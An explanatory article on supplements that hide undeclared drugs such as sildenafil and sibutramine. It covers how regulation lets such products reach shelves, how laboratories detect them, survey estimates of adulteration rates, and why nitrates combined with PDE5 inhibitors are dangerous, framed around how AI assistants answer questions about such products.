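# How AI assistants should answer questions about supplements that often contain hidden drugs

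## What is a tainted supplement, and how does one reach the shelf?

Dietary supplements are products people swallow to add vitamins, minerals, herbs or similar substances to their diet. A tainted supplement also contains a drug or drug-like chemical, usually one that isn't listed on the label. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has identified over a thousand such products in recent years, according to its flyer for shops and distributors, *Tainted Products Marketed as Dietary Supplements and Foods* (2025). Sellers typically promote them for sex, weight loss or bodybuilding, and sometimes for joint pain, diabetes or sleep. The hidden ingredients include prescription drugs, drugs that FDA has banned as unsafe, anabolic steroids and some new, untested chemicals.

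People ask AI assistants about these products, often in a single line such as "Is this natural male enhancement pill safe?" The assistant can read the user's words and perhaps the text of the label, but it can't examine the capsule. It can reply in roughly three ways.

In a blanket refusal, the assistant declines to discuss the product and at most tells the user to see a doctor: "I can't advise on sexual enhancement products. Please speak to your doctor."

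Neutral information describes the labelled ingredients and the evidence for them but doesn't mention hidden drugs. For example, an assistant might say, "The label lists ginseng and maca, which people have long taken for sexual function. The evidence that either one helps is limited."

A risk-flagging reply answers the question and adds the specific risk, who is most at risk, and what to do: "I can't call it safe, because pills like this often contain sildenafil, the drug in Viagra, without listing it on the label. You shouldn't take it if you take nitroglycerin or another nitrate for your heart, because the combination can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure. I'd suggest asking a pharmacist about safer options."

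The user can come to harm even if every word of the neutral reply is true, because the reply covers only what the label lists. Law and chemistry each partly explain how a prescription drug gets into a herbal capsule on an ordinary shelf.

### What the law asks of a seller

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 governs supplements in the United States and made them a category of food. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Dietary Supplements* describes the policy as a balance between letting FDA act against unsafe or adulterated products and keeping it from putting unreasonable barriers in the way of safe ones. So a drug company must prove that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but a supplement company doesn't have to, and FDA has no authority to approve supplements in advance.

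The one partial exception is for a "new dietary ingredient", meaning one that nobody marketed in the US before October 15, 1994. A company using one must usually send FDA its safety evidence at least 75 days before sale, according to the agency's *Questions and Answers on Dietary Supplements*, but it doesn't need the agency's approval. For other products, the company judges safety itself, and most can lawfully go on sale without FDA knowing, as Cara Welch of FDA has explained.

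Tainted supplements are illegal. The law generally excludes approved drugs from the definition of a supplement, unless companies had already sold the ingredient as a supplement or food. This exclusion still causes disputes over ordinary ingredients. *FDA proposes NAC supplement rule amid drug preclusion debate* (Stern, 2026) reports that FDA proposed a rule on November 16, 2026, to let companies sell N-acetylcysteine as a supplement after years of doubt about its status, and that this was the agency's first use of its power to make such exceptions. Labels must also list every ingredient, and manufacturers must follow practices that help ensure the identity, purity, strength and composition of their products. A herbal capsule with undeclared sildenafil breaks several of these rules, but it reaches the shelf because nobody outside the company has to examine it first.

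Once supplements are on sale, FDA inspects factories, checks imports, monitors the market and reads injury reports. FDA (2022) explained in a fact sheet that it can ask a company for a voluntary recall or act to remove a dangerous product. But it does not routinely analyse what supplements contain. Its limited laboratory time goes first to public health emergencies and products that may have hurt someone, then to products already under suspicion, and last to samples from inspections and shops. FDA also has no complete list of the supplements on sale, because it often does not know when a new one appears. Food Safety Magazine reported that the American College of Physicians regards this kind of surveillance as "inadequate to protect public health".

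*Senator Reintroduces Dietary Supplement Legislation* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Senator Dick Durbin's 2022 and 2024 bills to give the agency that list failed, and that he introduced a third on January 15, 2026. The bill was still in committee in July, according to NutraIngredients (2026). After the November elections, mandatory listing was still a proposal and was likely to be disputed in the new Congress, according to Stern's *Supplement groups seek bipartisan progress after midterms* (2026). A mandatory list would help FDA find products and trace their makers. It would do less about hidden drugs, because a company that leaves sildenafil off the label would presumably also omit it from the listing.

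Similarly, the European Union's Directive 2002/46/EC treats food supplements as foods in dose form, such as capsules or measured liquids, and forbids sellers to claim that they prevent, treat or cure disease. In *Regulation of Food Supplements and Pharmacists' Responsibility in Professional Practice*, Niculaș, Blaj and colleagues (2026) found that rules still vary between member states and that online shops can reach buyers in countries where nobody has registered the product. European regulators class a supplement with a hidden drug as a "medicine in disguise", a type of falsified medicine. This classification has not kept such products out of the EU. *Notifications and Health Consequences of Unauthorized Pharmaceuticals in Food Supplements* counted 180 products with undeclared erection drugs in the EU's food-alert records.

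### Four ways a capsule can differ from its label

People use "adulterated", "contaminated" and "fake" loosely for several different faults. The most important here is the deliberate addition of a drug. *A Framework for Developing Intake and Use Guidance for Dietary Supplement Bioactives* calls this "pharmaceutical adulteration" and distinguishes it from adulteration done to save money, because an added drug can directly create or increase a health risk.

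Plant substitution is a different and very common problem. A supplier sells one species as another, out of greed or carelessness. *Multi-Platform Metabolomics for Fraud Detection in Spices and Botanical Food Supplements* (Gođevac, Ivanović and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "false arnica", a different plant that suppliers pass off as *Arnica montana*. Often the buyer loses only money, but sometimes the substitute is poisonous. Suppliers have replaced licorice root with the root of *Abrus precatorius*, which is also called "Indian licorice" and contains the highly toxic protein abrin.

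Accidental contamination happens when a substance gets into a product unintentionally, for instance from badly cleaned machinery. It can be hard to distinguish from deliberate adulteration. In Singapore, a patient took a sexual enhancement product called Power 1 Walnut, suffered a severe drop in blood sugar and died. The product contained sildenafil, which has an obvious purpose in such a pill, and glibenclamide, a diabetes drug that does not. *Retrospective Study of Reported Adverse Events Due to Complementary Health Products* suggests contamination or a mix-up of ingredients during manufacture as possible reasons, but cannot confirm either. If so, the pill was both deliberately adulterated and accidentally contaminated, and the accidental ingredient probably caused the harm.

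The last fault is a wrong dose of an ingredient named on the label. A maker can dilute an expensive herb with undeclared starch or maltodextrin, so that the capsule holds less of the herb than the buyer paid for, or can measure badly and put in too much. US rules make a wrong dose harder for a buyer to notice, because they set no general limit on how much of an ingredient a serving may contain and don't require a label to give the amount of each dietary ingredient in a "proprietary blend".

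These distinctions matter for an assistant because the remedies differ. Checking the dose on the label may help someone who takes too much of a declared herb, but it won't help someone whose herbal pill contains hidden sildenafil.

### Why a seller adds a drug

The hidden drug makes the product work. A man who takes a "herbal" pill and gets an erection within the hour has good reason to buy it again, and he will credit the herbs. FDA lists the promise "works in 30 minutes" as a red flag because an effect that fast is more typical of a drug than of a root extract. The profit motive also fits the types of product that are usually spiked, which are those for sex, weight loss and pain. Their buyers can tell fairly soon whether the product works. Someone who takes vitamin D mostly feels nothing whether it works or not, so a seller has much less to gain from spiking it.

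Leaving the drug off the label also lets the seller avoid the scrutiny that a medicine would attract and reach customers who want something "natural". Some of these customers are avoiding the drug on medical advice. Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA Lacks Ability to Effectively Safeguard Public From Risky Supplements* describes men who cannot use Viagra or Cialis because of their other medicines, and who turn to supplements without realising that these contain the ingredients they should avoid. Other buyers knowingly look for products that contain prescription drugs, and they learn little from a warning.

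A buyer cannot detect a hidden drug by inspecting the supplement. A standard Viagra tablet contains 50 milligrams of sildenafil, and that much powder is easy to hide in a capsule of ground herbs. Buyers swallow capsules without tasting them, and sellers have also put erection drugs into coffee, chocolate and honey, whose strong flavours can mask the taste. The label did not declare the drug in 757 of the 776 tainted products that FDA recorded from 2007 through 2016, according to *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements*.

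Knowing the brand may not help either. *Cross-Analytical Strategies to Tackle "Medicines in Disguise" Presented as Food Supplements* (Nzoughet Kouassi, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2025) reports an analysis of four samples of a product called Castanha da India Indiana. Two contained the painkiller diclofenac. The other two contained a different painkiller, piroxicam, and the steroid dexamethasone acetate. Finishing one bottle without trouble would therefore have been little evidence that the next was safe.

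### How a laboratory finds the drug

The usual method has two stages. In the first, liquid chromatography, the analyst dissolves the sample and pumps the liquid through a narrow column packed with fine particles. Different molecules pass through at different speeds, so they come out one after another. In the second, a mass spectrometer weighs the molecules, breaks them apart and weighs the pieces. The analyst compares the weights, and the time each substance took to come out, with those of known drugs. A good match on all of them identifies the drug with high confidence.

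Asteggiano, Di Bernardo and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Sex Wellness Products Screening Using a Portable/Field Deployable MS*, tried a 17-kilogram version of the mass spectrometer on products from markets, shops and police seizures, and confirmed the results in a full laboratory. All 14 tablets that declared a drug contained that drug, including cheap ones from street markets. All five herbal products contained a drug that their labels didn't declare. Four of them, a tea and three liquids, contained sildenafil, and the fifth, a capsule, contained a close chemical relative of it. The products were too few and too hand-picked to show how common tainting is. The team roughly estimated that sildenafil made up 0.04% of one liquid by weight and 5.2% of another, a 130-fold difference that a buyer could not have seen from the labels.

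Simpler tests exist, but they can miss hidden drugs. Rapid kits use antibodies that bind to a particular target, so they can react to the wrong substance or miss a drug they weren't designed to detect. DNA tests can confirm which plant is in a raw powder, but they can't detect synthetic drugs, which have no DNA, so a capsule containing sildenafil could still pass.

Analogues are harder to detect than known drugs. An analogue is a chemical variant of a known drug, and often it has never been tested in people. A chemist makes one by changing a small part of the drug's molecule, hoping to keep its effect. Because the new substance has a different molecular weight or passes through a chromatography column in a different time, a test that screens only for listed drugs misses it.

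*Identification and Characterisation of New Vardenafil Analogue Illegally Added to Pressed Candies* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a hidden drug that a laboratory could have missed. Chinese regulators had picked a ginseng candy at random from the market, and the team compared it with seven reference substances, including vardenafil, another erection drug of the same class as sildenafil (the PDE5 inhibitors). One substance in the candy came out of the chromatography column at 19.2 minutes, but vardenafil comes out at 14.9, and none of the other six matched either. A laboratory that checked only for listed drugs could have passed the candy at that point. The team kept going because the unknown substance absorbed ultraviolet light much as vardenafil does. It was heavier than vardenafil by one carbon and two hydrogen atoms, and nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows how the atoms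 in a molecule are connected, placed the difference in a side chain. The team found nothing similar in ginseng extract alone, which makes a natural origin very unlikely.

One way around the problem is to test what a substance does. Mohd Yusop, Xiao and Fu (2020), in *Isolation and identification of an isomeric sildenafil analogue as an adulterant*, tested an instant coffee from a Malaysian online shop and found that it blocked PDE5, the enzyme that drugs like Viagra act on. Identifying the molecule responsible took far longer. Its weight matched two entries in a library of 95 known drugs and analogues, because the two contain the same atoms in different arrangements. To tell them apart, the team ran 85 separate extractions, collected about two milligrams of the substance, and identified it as an analogue of sildenafil.

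The advertisement for that coffee had included a certificate of analysis stating that it was free of adulterants such as sildenafil, vardenafil and tadalafil. The certificate may well have been accurate about those three drugs. If a user pastes a similar certificate into a chat and asks whether the product is safe, the assistant can conclude at most that the product doesn't contain the three drugs named.

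## How likely is a product to contain a hidden drug?

An assistant can't test the capsule, but it can know how often laboratories have found drugs in similar products. *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements* analysed FDA's public list of tainted products from 2007 through 2016 and counted 776 entries after merging repeat warnings that came within six months of each other. Sellers had promoted 45.5% of these products for sexual enhancement, 40.9% for weight loss and 11.9% for muscle building. The other 14 were mostly for joint or muscle pain. About a fifth of the entries (20.2%) contained more than one drug, and two products contained six each.

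The list is good evidence of which drug to expect in each type of product. Among the sexual enhancement products, 81.3% contained sildenafil or one of its analogues. Among the weight-loss products, 84.9% contained sibutramine, an appetite suppressant that left the US market in 2010 because of cardiovascular risk. Among the muscle-building products, 89.1% contained steroids or steroid-like substances. Nine of the ten products for joint or muscle pain contained the painkiller diclofenac, the steroid dexamethasone or both. So an assistant can name the likely drug even if it doesn't know how likely the product is to contain one.

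The same categories still account for most of the products found to contain hidden drugs. For *Adulteration of Brain Health (Cognitive, Mood, and Sleep Enhancement) Food Supplements* (2024), Paiva, Correia and colleagues searched the FDA's database through December 2023 and found 1,264 products with undeclared drugs. Of these, 53.6% were for sexual enhancement, 34.5% for weight loss, 8.6% for bodybuilding, 2.5% for joint pain, arthritis and gout, and 0.9% for everything else.

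### Why FDA's list gives no rate

Sexual enhancement products account for 353 entries on the list, or 45.5% of the tainted products. That percentage is not the chance that a sexual enhancement pill contains a drug, because the list leaves out every product that passed. Calculating an adulteration rate would require knowing how many sexual enhancement products FDA tested, which is unknown. The rate would be 88% if FDA had tested 400 of them, but 3.5% if it had tested 10,000.

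The list also depends on where FDA looked. Of the 303 products it listed from 2014 to 2016, at least 117 came from online sampling and 104 from international mail, so the list is a poor guide to what ordinary shops sell. A single recall can also skew the list. One announcement in 2009 named 66 muscle-building products, and 89 of the decade's 92 muscle-building entries date from 2009 or 2010. A few of the recalled products may never have been tested, because a company under suspicion sometimes recalls everything it sells. But many tainted products never reach the list. In a disclaimer quoted in *Buyer Beware*, FDA describes the entries as "a small fraction of the potentially hazardous products" on sale.

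The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a supplement trade association, has used the same list to argue that the problem is shrinking. According to Nutritional Outlook's *Journal review mischaracterizes dietary supplements says CRN*, the association pointed out that FDA identified fewer adulterated products in 2017–2021 than in earlier years, and none for muscle building. It credited enforcement and responsible companies for the decline. It may be right, but the list would also have become shorter if FDA had tested less.

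European alerts also come without a count of the products that passed. *Notifications and Health Consequences of Unauthorized Pharmaceuticals in Food Supplements* counted 474 alerts about drugs in supplements from 2011 through 2022. *Phosphodiesterase Type 5 Inhibitors as Chemical Hazards in Honey and Honey-Based Products* found three alerts about erection drugs in honey in the first half of 2026, against two in all of 2025, and suggested that adulteration of honey may be rising fast. Such small counts are very weak evidence of a rise, especially when nobody knows how many jars inspectors tested.

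### Sexual enhancement products

To get a rate, researchers have to buy a set of products, test all of them and report the clean ones as well. Even then, the rate depends heavily on which products they buy.

Jairoun, Al-Hemyari and colleagues (2022) came closest to a random sample in *Screening and Determination of Synthetic PDE-5 Inhibitors in Adulterated Sexual Enhancement Supplements*. They listed 1,500 pharmacies, food shops and health stores in the United Arab Emirates, chose among them at random by location and type, and took one random packet from each shop chosen. Of the 158 products, 22 (13.9%) contained undeclared sildenafil, tadalafil or vardenafil. Allowing for sampling error, they estimated the rate at between 8.5% and 19.4%.

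This figure could overstate or understate how often products are deliberately spiked. The smallest amount the team detected would have given the user less than a ten-millionth of a gram a day, which is far too little to work and looks more like contamination than a deliberate addition. But the laboratory used reference samples of only three drugs, so it could have missed products whose only hidden drug was an analogue. The Emirates also require companies to register supplements before sale, which Jairoun and colleagues suggest may explain why their rate was lower than most others.

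A survey in California found a much higher rate. In *Cross-Sectional Survey of Adulterated Sexual Enhancement Products Sold in the Sacramento Area*, Fischer, Tucker and colleagues (2023) bought 102 different products from 28 shops in 2016 and 2017 and screened them for 19 PDE5 inhibitors. Of these products, 68 (67%) contained at least one of the drugs. None of the labels declared a drug.

The share of products containing a drug varied widely by type of shop. Of the 75 products from petrol stations, liquor stores, cigarette shops and mini-marts, 66 (88%) contained a drug, compared with two of the 27 (7%) from pharmacies, health stores and supermarkets. The split by packaging was similar, with a drug in 65 of 73 single-pill blister packs and three of 29 bottles. Since most of the tainted products were single pills from small shops, the survey can't show whether the shop or the packaging is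 the better warning sign. Either way, a single pill from a petrol station is much more likely to contain a drug than a bottle from a pharmacy.

Fischer and colleagues did not sample at random. They went to busy, accessible places, bought what was visible on the day, and sometimes looked for products that FDA had already named. Including FDA-named products made little difference to the overall rate. Eighteen of the products had appeared in FDA warnings, and 13 of them contained a drug. Excluding those 18 leaves 55 of 84 products with a drug, which is still 65%. The mix of shops matters far more. If the team had bought three-quarters of its products in pharmacies and supermarkets instead of a quarter, and the rate in each type of shop had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 28%.

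The rate also depended on which drugs the laboratory tested for. Nine of the 68 tainted products contained only analogues. A laboratory that tested just for sildenafil, tadalafil and vardenafil, as the one in the Emirates did, would have found 59 tainted products, a rate of 58% instead of 67%.

The link between a product's stated country of origin and hidden drugs differed between Sacramento and the Emirates. In Sacramento, 64 of the 80 products with a stated US origin contained a drug, compared with four of the 21 with no stated origin. In the Emirates, products with no stated origin were more likely to be tainted. An assistant that treated either pattern as a general rule would mislead people in the other market.

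Two smaller European surveys found rates of around 70%. For *Survey on Sildenafil, Tadalafil, and Vardenafil Concentrations in Food Supplements*, Petkova-Gueorguieva, Gueorguiev and colleagues (2022) bought 20 products in Bulgaria from websites, social networks and pharmacies, and found undeclared drugs in 14. All 20 were marketed as completely natural. With so few products, sampling error alone means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%.

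In Romania, *Determination of Phosphodiesterase Type-5 Inhibitors (PDE-5) in Dietary Supplements* (Gheorghiu, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2023) found drugs in 11 of 15 products (73.3%). The researchers chose the products partly by their listed ingredients and partly by users' reported satisfaction. Choosing by satisfaction biases the sample toward products that contain drugs, because a pill with sildenafil in it is more likely to satisfy its users.

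A made-up example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 14 of every 100 products contain a drug, and that three-quarters of those products please their users but only a quarter of the drug-free ones do. Then about 32 products have happy users, and 10 or 11 of those contain a drug. A researcher who bought only well-reviewed products would find a rate of about 33%, more than twice the true rate. For the same reason, when a user tells an assistant that a herbal pill "really works", that makes it more likely that the pill contains a hidden drug.

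Surveys elsewhere have found the same wide range of rates. Fischer and colleagues cite 10 tainted products out of 64 in the Czech Republic (16%) and 34 out of 62 in Malaysia (55%). Jairoun and colleagues cite rates of 23% among 80 samples in Iran, 61% in a French study and 81% among 74 products in an American one. *Herbal medicines adulteration with erectile dysfunction pharmaceuticals in sub-Saharan Africa* cites a survey of street markets and pharmacies in Kampala, Uganda, that found erection drugs in 54% of the herbal products analysed.

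### Weight-loss products

*From 'traditional' remedies to 'modern' supplements* (Phan, Kongkaew and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis that pooled 22 laboratory studies of "natural" slimming products. Its central estimate, reported as a median, was that 37.5% of products contained an undeclared synthetic substance.

The individual studies found rates from 0% to 100%, but the extremes are less informative than they look. One of the studies at 100%, from Romania, tested only two products. Another, from Thailand, demonstrated a new sensor for sibutramine, and chemists who build a sensor have a good reason to pick samples that are likely to contain the target. The studies at 0% came from India and Australia, and the Australian one was so small that the true rate could plausibly have been 25%. Still, by the usual statistical measure, about 93% of the variation between studies reflected real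 differences in what the researchers bought, where they bought it and what they looked for, rather than chance variation from small samples.

The studies are especially hard to compare because they tested for different substances. Some count caffeine as an adulterant, and one of these tested only for caffeine and found it in 40% of its samples. Undeclared caffeine is a labelling fault and can matter to someone with a heart condition, but few people who ask about hidden drugs mean caffeine. A Brazilian study tested only for diuretics, so it would have missed sibutramine.

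The estimate for sibutramine alone avoids most of this confusion. Phan and colleagues put it at 21.8%, with a range of 11.9% to 33.5%. *Notifications and Health Consequences of Unauthorized Pharmaceuticals in Food Supplements* cites a survey in the Emirates with similar results. Sibutramine was in 15.3% of the weight-loss products, the withdrawn laxative phenolphthalein in 13.9% and the antidepressant fluoxetine in 5.1%. Between 15% and 34% of the products contained at least one of the three, depending on how many contained more than one.

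Phan and colleagues also compared places of purchase. The estimates were 14.8% for pharmacies, 27.7% for herb and grocery shops, 35.8% for the internet and 79.4% for local markets. Each figure comes from only three to five studies, and the differences between places were not statistically significant. But the order agrees with what Fischer and colleagues found in Sacramento, which makes it easier to believe.

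Another weakness is that the studies in the review are old, published between 2012 and 2021. Those from 2020 and 2021 gave a lower estimate (23.3%) than those from 2016 to 2018 (54.4%), but the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, adulteration may have declined, or later researchers may just have bought products from different places.

A more recent American study found fewer hidden drugs. Crawford, Avula and colleagues searched Google in June 2023 for weight-loss supplements with discounts for soldiers and bought 30 products from 12 companies (*Label Accuracy of Weight Loss Dietary Supplements Marketed Online With Military Discounts*, 2024). Twenty-five had inaccurate labels, and seven contained something not listed on the label.

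Three of the 30 products (10%) contained hidden synthetic stimulants. A fourth contained yohimbine, a plant alkaloid that is also a prescription drug, and counting it raises the rate of hidden drugs to 13%. It would be wrong to quote the rate as 7 of 30, because that figure includes three products whose extra substances were a compound found in green tea, safflower (a cheap substitute for saffron), and butyrylcarnitine (a relative of a common supplement ingredient). The researchers also say that the 30 products don't represent the whole market.

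### Sports and muscle-building products

The distinction between "hidden" and "prohibited" matters even more for sports supplements. In *Presence and Quantity of Botanical Ingredients With Purported Performance-Enhancing Properties*, Cohen, Avula and colleagues (2023) analysed 57 products bought online whose labels listed one of five plant ingredients that sellers promote as stimulants or muscle builders. Of these, 23 contained no detectable amount of the listed ingredient, and seven (12%) contained at least one ingredient that the FDA prohibits.

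In four of those seven, the label named every prohibited ingredient that the laboratory found. Only three of the 57 products (5%) contained one that the label left out. If the user pastes in a label that lists deterenol or octodrine, both unapproved stimulants, the assistant can recognise the name and warn about it. When a drug isn't on the label, the assistant can rely only on how often tested products contained a hidden drug.

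Al-Saad, Aljaal and colleagues (2026) give a somewhat higher figure in *Systematic review of undeclared prohibited substances and pharmacological adulterants in dietary supplements*. They examined 44 studies and concluded that about 9–15% of tested supplements contained prohibited substances or unapproved drugs, mainly stimulants and anabolic agents. They also mention an Australian survey of sports supplements sold online, in which the share was 35%.

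These numbers are more useful to an athlete than to an ordinary buyer. "Prohibited" here mostly means prohibited in sport, and most of the substances in the Australian survey were stimulants that occur naturally in plants, some of them named on the label. The review's 9–15% may also be too high, because the review excluded studies "lacking evidence of contamination". If that rule removed surveys that had found nothing, the remaining ones would overstate the problem.

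Rates are hardest to estimate for hidden steroids in muscle-building products. FDA's list includes some of these products, but nearly all of those entries date from 2009 and 2010. Cohen and colleagues looked for particular plant ingredients and prohibited stimulants, so their survey can't provide a rate for steroids.

### Samples from people who fell ill

Some of the highest rates of hidden drugs come from tests of products that doctors or regulators already suspected. *Analysis of adverse event reports associated with complementary health products in Singapore* (Quek, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) covers 727 reports of harm from supplements and traditional medicines between 2017 and 2023. The regulator's laboratory tested 73 products and found undeclared drugs in 56 (77%).

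The 77% describes 73 products that were tested after someone took them and became ill, a doctor connected the illness with the product, a sample was still available, and officials thought it suspicious enough to test. It is therefore not the chance that a product in a Singapore shop contains a drug. Often the illness itself was a sign of the drug. For example, too much steroid can cause Cushing's syndrome, a set of changes such as a round face and rapid weight gain, and 26 of the 32 patients who developed it had taken a product that contained hidden drugs. If all the untested products contained no hidden drugs, the share among the 727 reports would be about 8%, but all of those reports also involved products that someone blamed for an illness.

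The Singapore figures are more useful for comparing types of product. Undeclared drugs were found in 27.1% of the reports about Malay, Indian and other traditional medicines, in 10.3% of those about Chinese proprietary medicines, and in only three of the 495 reports about health supplements (0.6%). Singapore counts vitamins, minerals and amino acids as health supplements, as well as plant extracts.

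This is about the best available estimate of a rate for ordinary vitamins and minerals, but it is a weak one because the laboratory didn't test most of the 495 products. Nearly three-quarters of the reports concerned glucosamine, a joint supplement often made from shellfish, and described allergic reactions that gave little reason to look for a drug. An Italian team searched more broadly, screening 110 food supplements for 124 forbidden substances, and *Notifications and Health Consequences of Unauthorized Pharmaceuticals in Food Supplements* reports that 4.5% failed. Some of those samples came from official inspections, which may have raised the rate.

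The risk of a hidden drug in plain vitamin C or calcium tablets seems low. Such products hardly appear among FDA's 1,264 entries, and sellers have little reason to spike them. But researchers who look for hidden drugs mostly buy the kinds of product they already suspect, so they rarely test these tablets, and there is too little data to put a precise number on the risk.

### What happens when someone tries several products

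The rates so far are for a single product, but many people try one, find it disappointing and buy another. Each new product raises their overall chance of taking a hidden drug, and that chance grows faster than they may expect.

Suppose the chance that any one product contains a hidden drug is *p*. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − *p*, and the chance that three products in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)³. The chance of meeting at least one hidden drug is therefore:

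1 − (1 − *p*)³

At the rate from the Emirates, *p* is 0.139. The chance that all three products are clean is 0.861 × 0.861 × 0.861, or about 0.64, so the chance that at least one contains a hidden drug is 36%. At a rate of 70%, as in Bulgaria, the chance that all three are clean is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027, so the chance that at least one contains a hidden drug is 97%.

The formula applies only if the three products are independent, meaning that whether one contains a drug doesn't change the chance that the others do. Real purchases often aren't independent. If three brands come from the same factory and are always either all spiked or all clean, the chance of encountering a drug is 13.9% whether someone tries one brand or all three.

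Shopping habits have a similar effect. Suppose half of all buyers use only petrol stations, where 88% of products contain a hidden drug, and the other half use only pharmacies, where 7% do. After three products, nearly all of the first group and about a fifth of the second will have bought at least one that contains a hidden drug, or roughly 60% of buyers overall. Putting the average rate of 48% into the formula would give 86%, which is too high for buyers overall and far too high for pharmacy customers.

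The calculation works best for someone who picks unrelated products from the kind of shop that the rate describes. For anyone else, it is a rough guide to how quickly the risk can grow. It also estimates only the chance of getting a hidden drug, not the harm, which depends on the drug, the dose and who takes it.

### The range an assistant could defend

The surveys support a range for each category rather than a single percentage. The ranges below are judgements, with more weight on surveys that sampled broadly and counted only undeclared drugs.

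| Type of product | Defensible range | Where a product is likely to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual enhancement | About 14% to 70% | Lower for pharmacies and for countries that require registration; close to 90% for single pills from petrol stations and liquor stores, on the Sacramento figures |
| Weight loss | About 10% to 50% | Lower for pharmacies; possibly well above the range for street and local markets |
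| Sports and pre-workout | About 5% to 15% | Higher if the count includes prohibited stimulants that the label names |
| Joint and muscle pain | No reliable rate | Hidden steroids and painkillers are well documented, especially in traditional remedies from informal sellers |
| Ordinary vitamins and minerals | No measured rate; probably below 5% | Lowest for plain products that promise no quick effect |

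The range for sexual enhancement products is very wide, so an assistant can give a much better estimate by asking where the user bought the pill, and whether it came as a single packet or in a bottle, than by quoting an average. In Sacramento, the rate was twelve times as high in small convenience shops as in pharmacies and supermarkets.

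## What do hidden sildenafil and hidden stimulants do to the body?

The harm from a hidden drug depends on the drug, the dose and the person. Hidden sildenafil causes at most a headache in many healthy men, but it can make blood pressure drop dangerously in someone who takes a nitrate for heart disease. Hidden stimulants raise blood pressure and pulse, and some have no established safe dose.

### How a nitrate and a PDE5 inhibitor combine

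Blood vessel walls contain muscle, which narrows the vessel when it tightens. The body loosens this muscle with nitric oxide, a gas that switches on an enzyme called guanylate cyclase inside the muscle cells. The enzyme makes a signalling molecule, cyclic GMP. *Angina in 2022* explains that as cyclic GMP builds up, calcium in the cell falls and the two proteins that tighten the muscle stop binding to each other. The muscle relaxes and the vessel widens. Another enzyme, PDE5, ends the process by breaking down cyclic GMP.

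Nitroglycerin and other nitrates release nitric oxide, which makes cells produce more cyclic GMP. Sildenafil and other PDE5 inhibitors slow the breakdown of cyclic GMP by blocking PDE5. Taking both can raise cyclic GMP to a very high level and widen blood vessels dangerously, according to *Future perspectives for PDE5 inhibitors bridging the gap between cardiovascular health*.

A simplified calculation shows how the two effects can multiply. If PDE5 removes a fixed fraction of the cyclic GMP each second, the level settles where production equals removal:

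level = amount produced per second ÷ fraction removed per second

If a nitrate doubles the production of cGMP and a PDE5 inhibitor halves the fraction removed, each drug alone doubles the cGMP level, and together they quadruple it. Real cells are more complicated, but this is roughly why two drugs that a person tolerates separately can be dangerous together.

Blood pressure then falls for two reasons. Relaxed arteries resist blood flow less. Nitrates also widen the veins, so more blood collects there, less returns to the heart, and the heart has less to pump. Standing up makes this worse because gravity holds blood in the legs. The person may faint. If narrowed arteries already limit the blood supply to the heart muscle, low pressure can reduce it further and cause a heart attack.

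*Sildenafil citrate potentiates the hypotensive effects of nitric oxide donor drugs* (Webb, Muirhead and colleagues, 2000) measured the fall in blood pressure in 16 men with stable angina (chest pain from narrowed heart arteries). The men took a nitrate tablet, isosorbide mononitrate, twice a day. They also took a single 50 mg dose of sildenafil and a placebo, one week apart, in either order. With the placebo, their standing blood pressure fell by an average of 25/15 mm Hg at its lowest point (the first number is the pressure during a heartbeat, the second between beats). With sildenafil, it fell by 52/29. A man whose first number started at 130 would have dropped to about 105 on the nitrate alone and to about 78 on both drugs.

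In a second trial, 15 men put nitroglycerin under their tongues an hour after taking sildenafil or a placebo. Their sitting blood pressure fell by 36/21 with sildenafil and by 26/12 with the placebo. The difference was smaller than in the first trial, perhaps partly because the men were sitting. Both trials were small, but they used an ordinary dose of sildenafil and compared each man with himself, so the interaction is not in doubt.

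Sildenafil lowers blood pressure much less when taken without nitrates. In *Effects of sildenafil citrate (viagra) on blood pressure*, 49 men took 100 mg, and their systolic pressure (the first number) was on average 6 mm Hg lower than on a night without the drug. The drop was larger in men aged 49 and over. *Erectile Dysfunction in the Elderly* reports that when healthy young volunteers took 100 to 200 mg, their standing blood pressure fell by an average of at most 10/7 mm Hg. Even 200 mg, twice the standard maximum dose, lowers a healthy young man's blood pressure far less than 50 mg lowers that of a man taking nitrates.

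Some people who take no heart medicine are also at risk. Poppers, which are recreational drugs such as amyl nitrite, release nitric oxide as nitroglycerin does. *Apparent Non-Response to Phosphodiesterase Type 5 Inhibitors in Erectile Dysfunction* lists them among the substances that nobody should combine with a PDE5 inhibitor. It also lists nicorandil, an angina drug, and riociguat, which stimulates guanylate cyclase directly.

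Alpha-blockers, which men take for an enlarged prostate or high blood pressure, are a lesser danger, and doctors sometimes prescribe them with a PDE5 inhibitor. Tamsulosin and silodosin act mainly on the prostate and bladder. Doxazosin and terazosin also relax blood vessels, so they are riskier to combine with a PDE5 inhibitor. Some other medicines, including the antibiotic erythromycin and the antifungal ketoconazole, slow the body's removal of sildenafil, so a given dose acts like a larger one.

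### How long the danger lasts

*Time course of the interaction between tadalafil and nitrates* measured how long tadalafil, a longer-acting drug than sildenafil, interacts with nitroglycerin. In this 2003 trial, 150 men took 20 mg of tadalafil or a placebo every day for a week, then took nitroglycerin at intervals after the last tablet. At 4, 8 and 24 hours, more men on tadalafil than on placebo had a standing blood pressure below 85 mm Hg. At 48 hours and later, the researchers found no significant difference.

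*2025 ACC AHA Guideline for Management of ACS* (Rao, 2025) therefore recommends that doctors treating suspected heart attacks avoid nitrates for 48 hours after a patient takes tadalafil, 24 hours after sildenafil or vardenafil, and 12 hours after avanafil, a newer drug of the same class. The manufacturers' product information is stricter. It allows a nitrate 48 hours after tadalafil only in a life-threatening situation and under close monitoring, and it gives no safe interval for sildenafil or vardenafil.

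These waiting times assume an ordinary dose. The body clears half the remaining sildenafil about every 4 hours and half the remaining tadalafil about every 17.5 hours. After the recommended wait, a little under 2% of the sildenafil or about 15% of the tadalafil is left. If a capsule holds four times the ordinary dose, the body needs two more halvings to reach the same level, which take another 8 hours for sildenafil and another 35 for tadalafil. No one can calculate a waiting time for an unapproved analogue, because researchers don't know how long it stays in the body.

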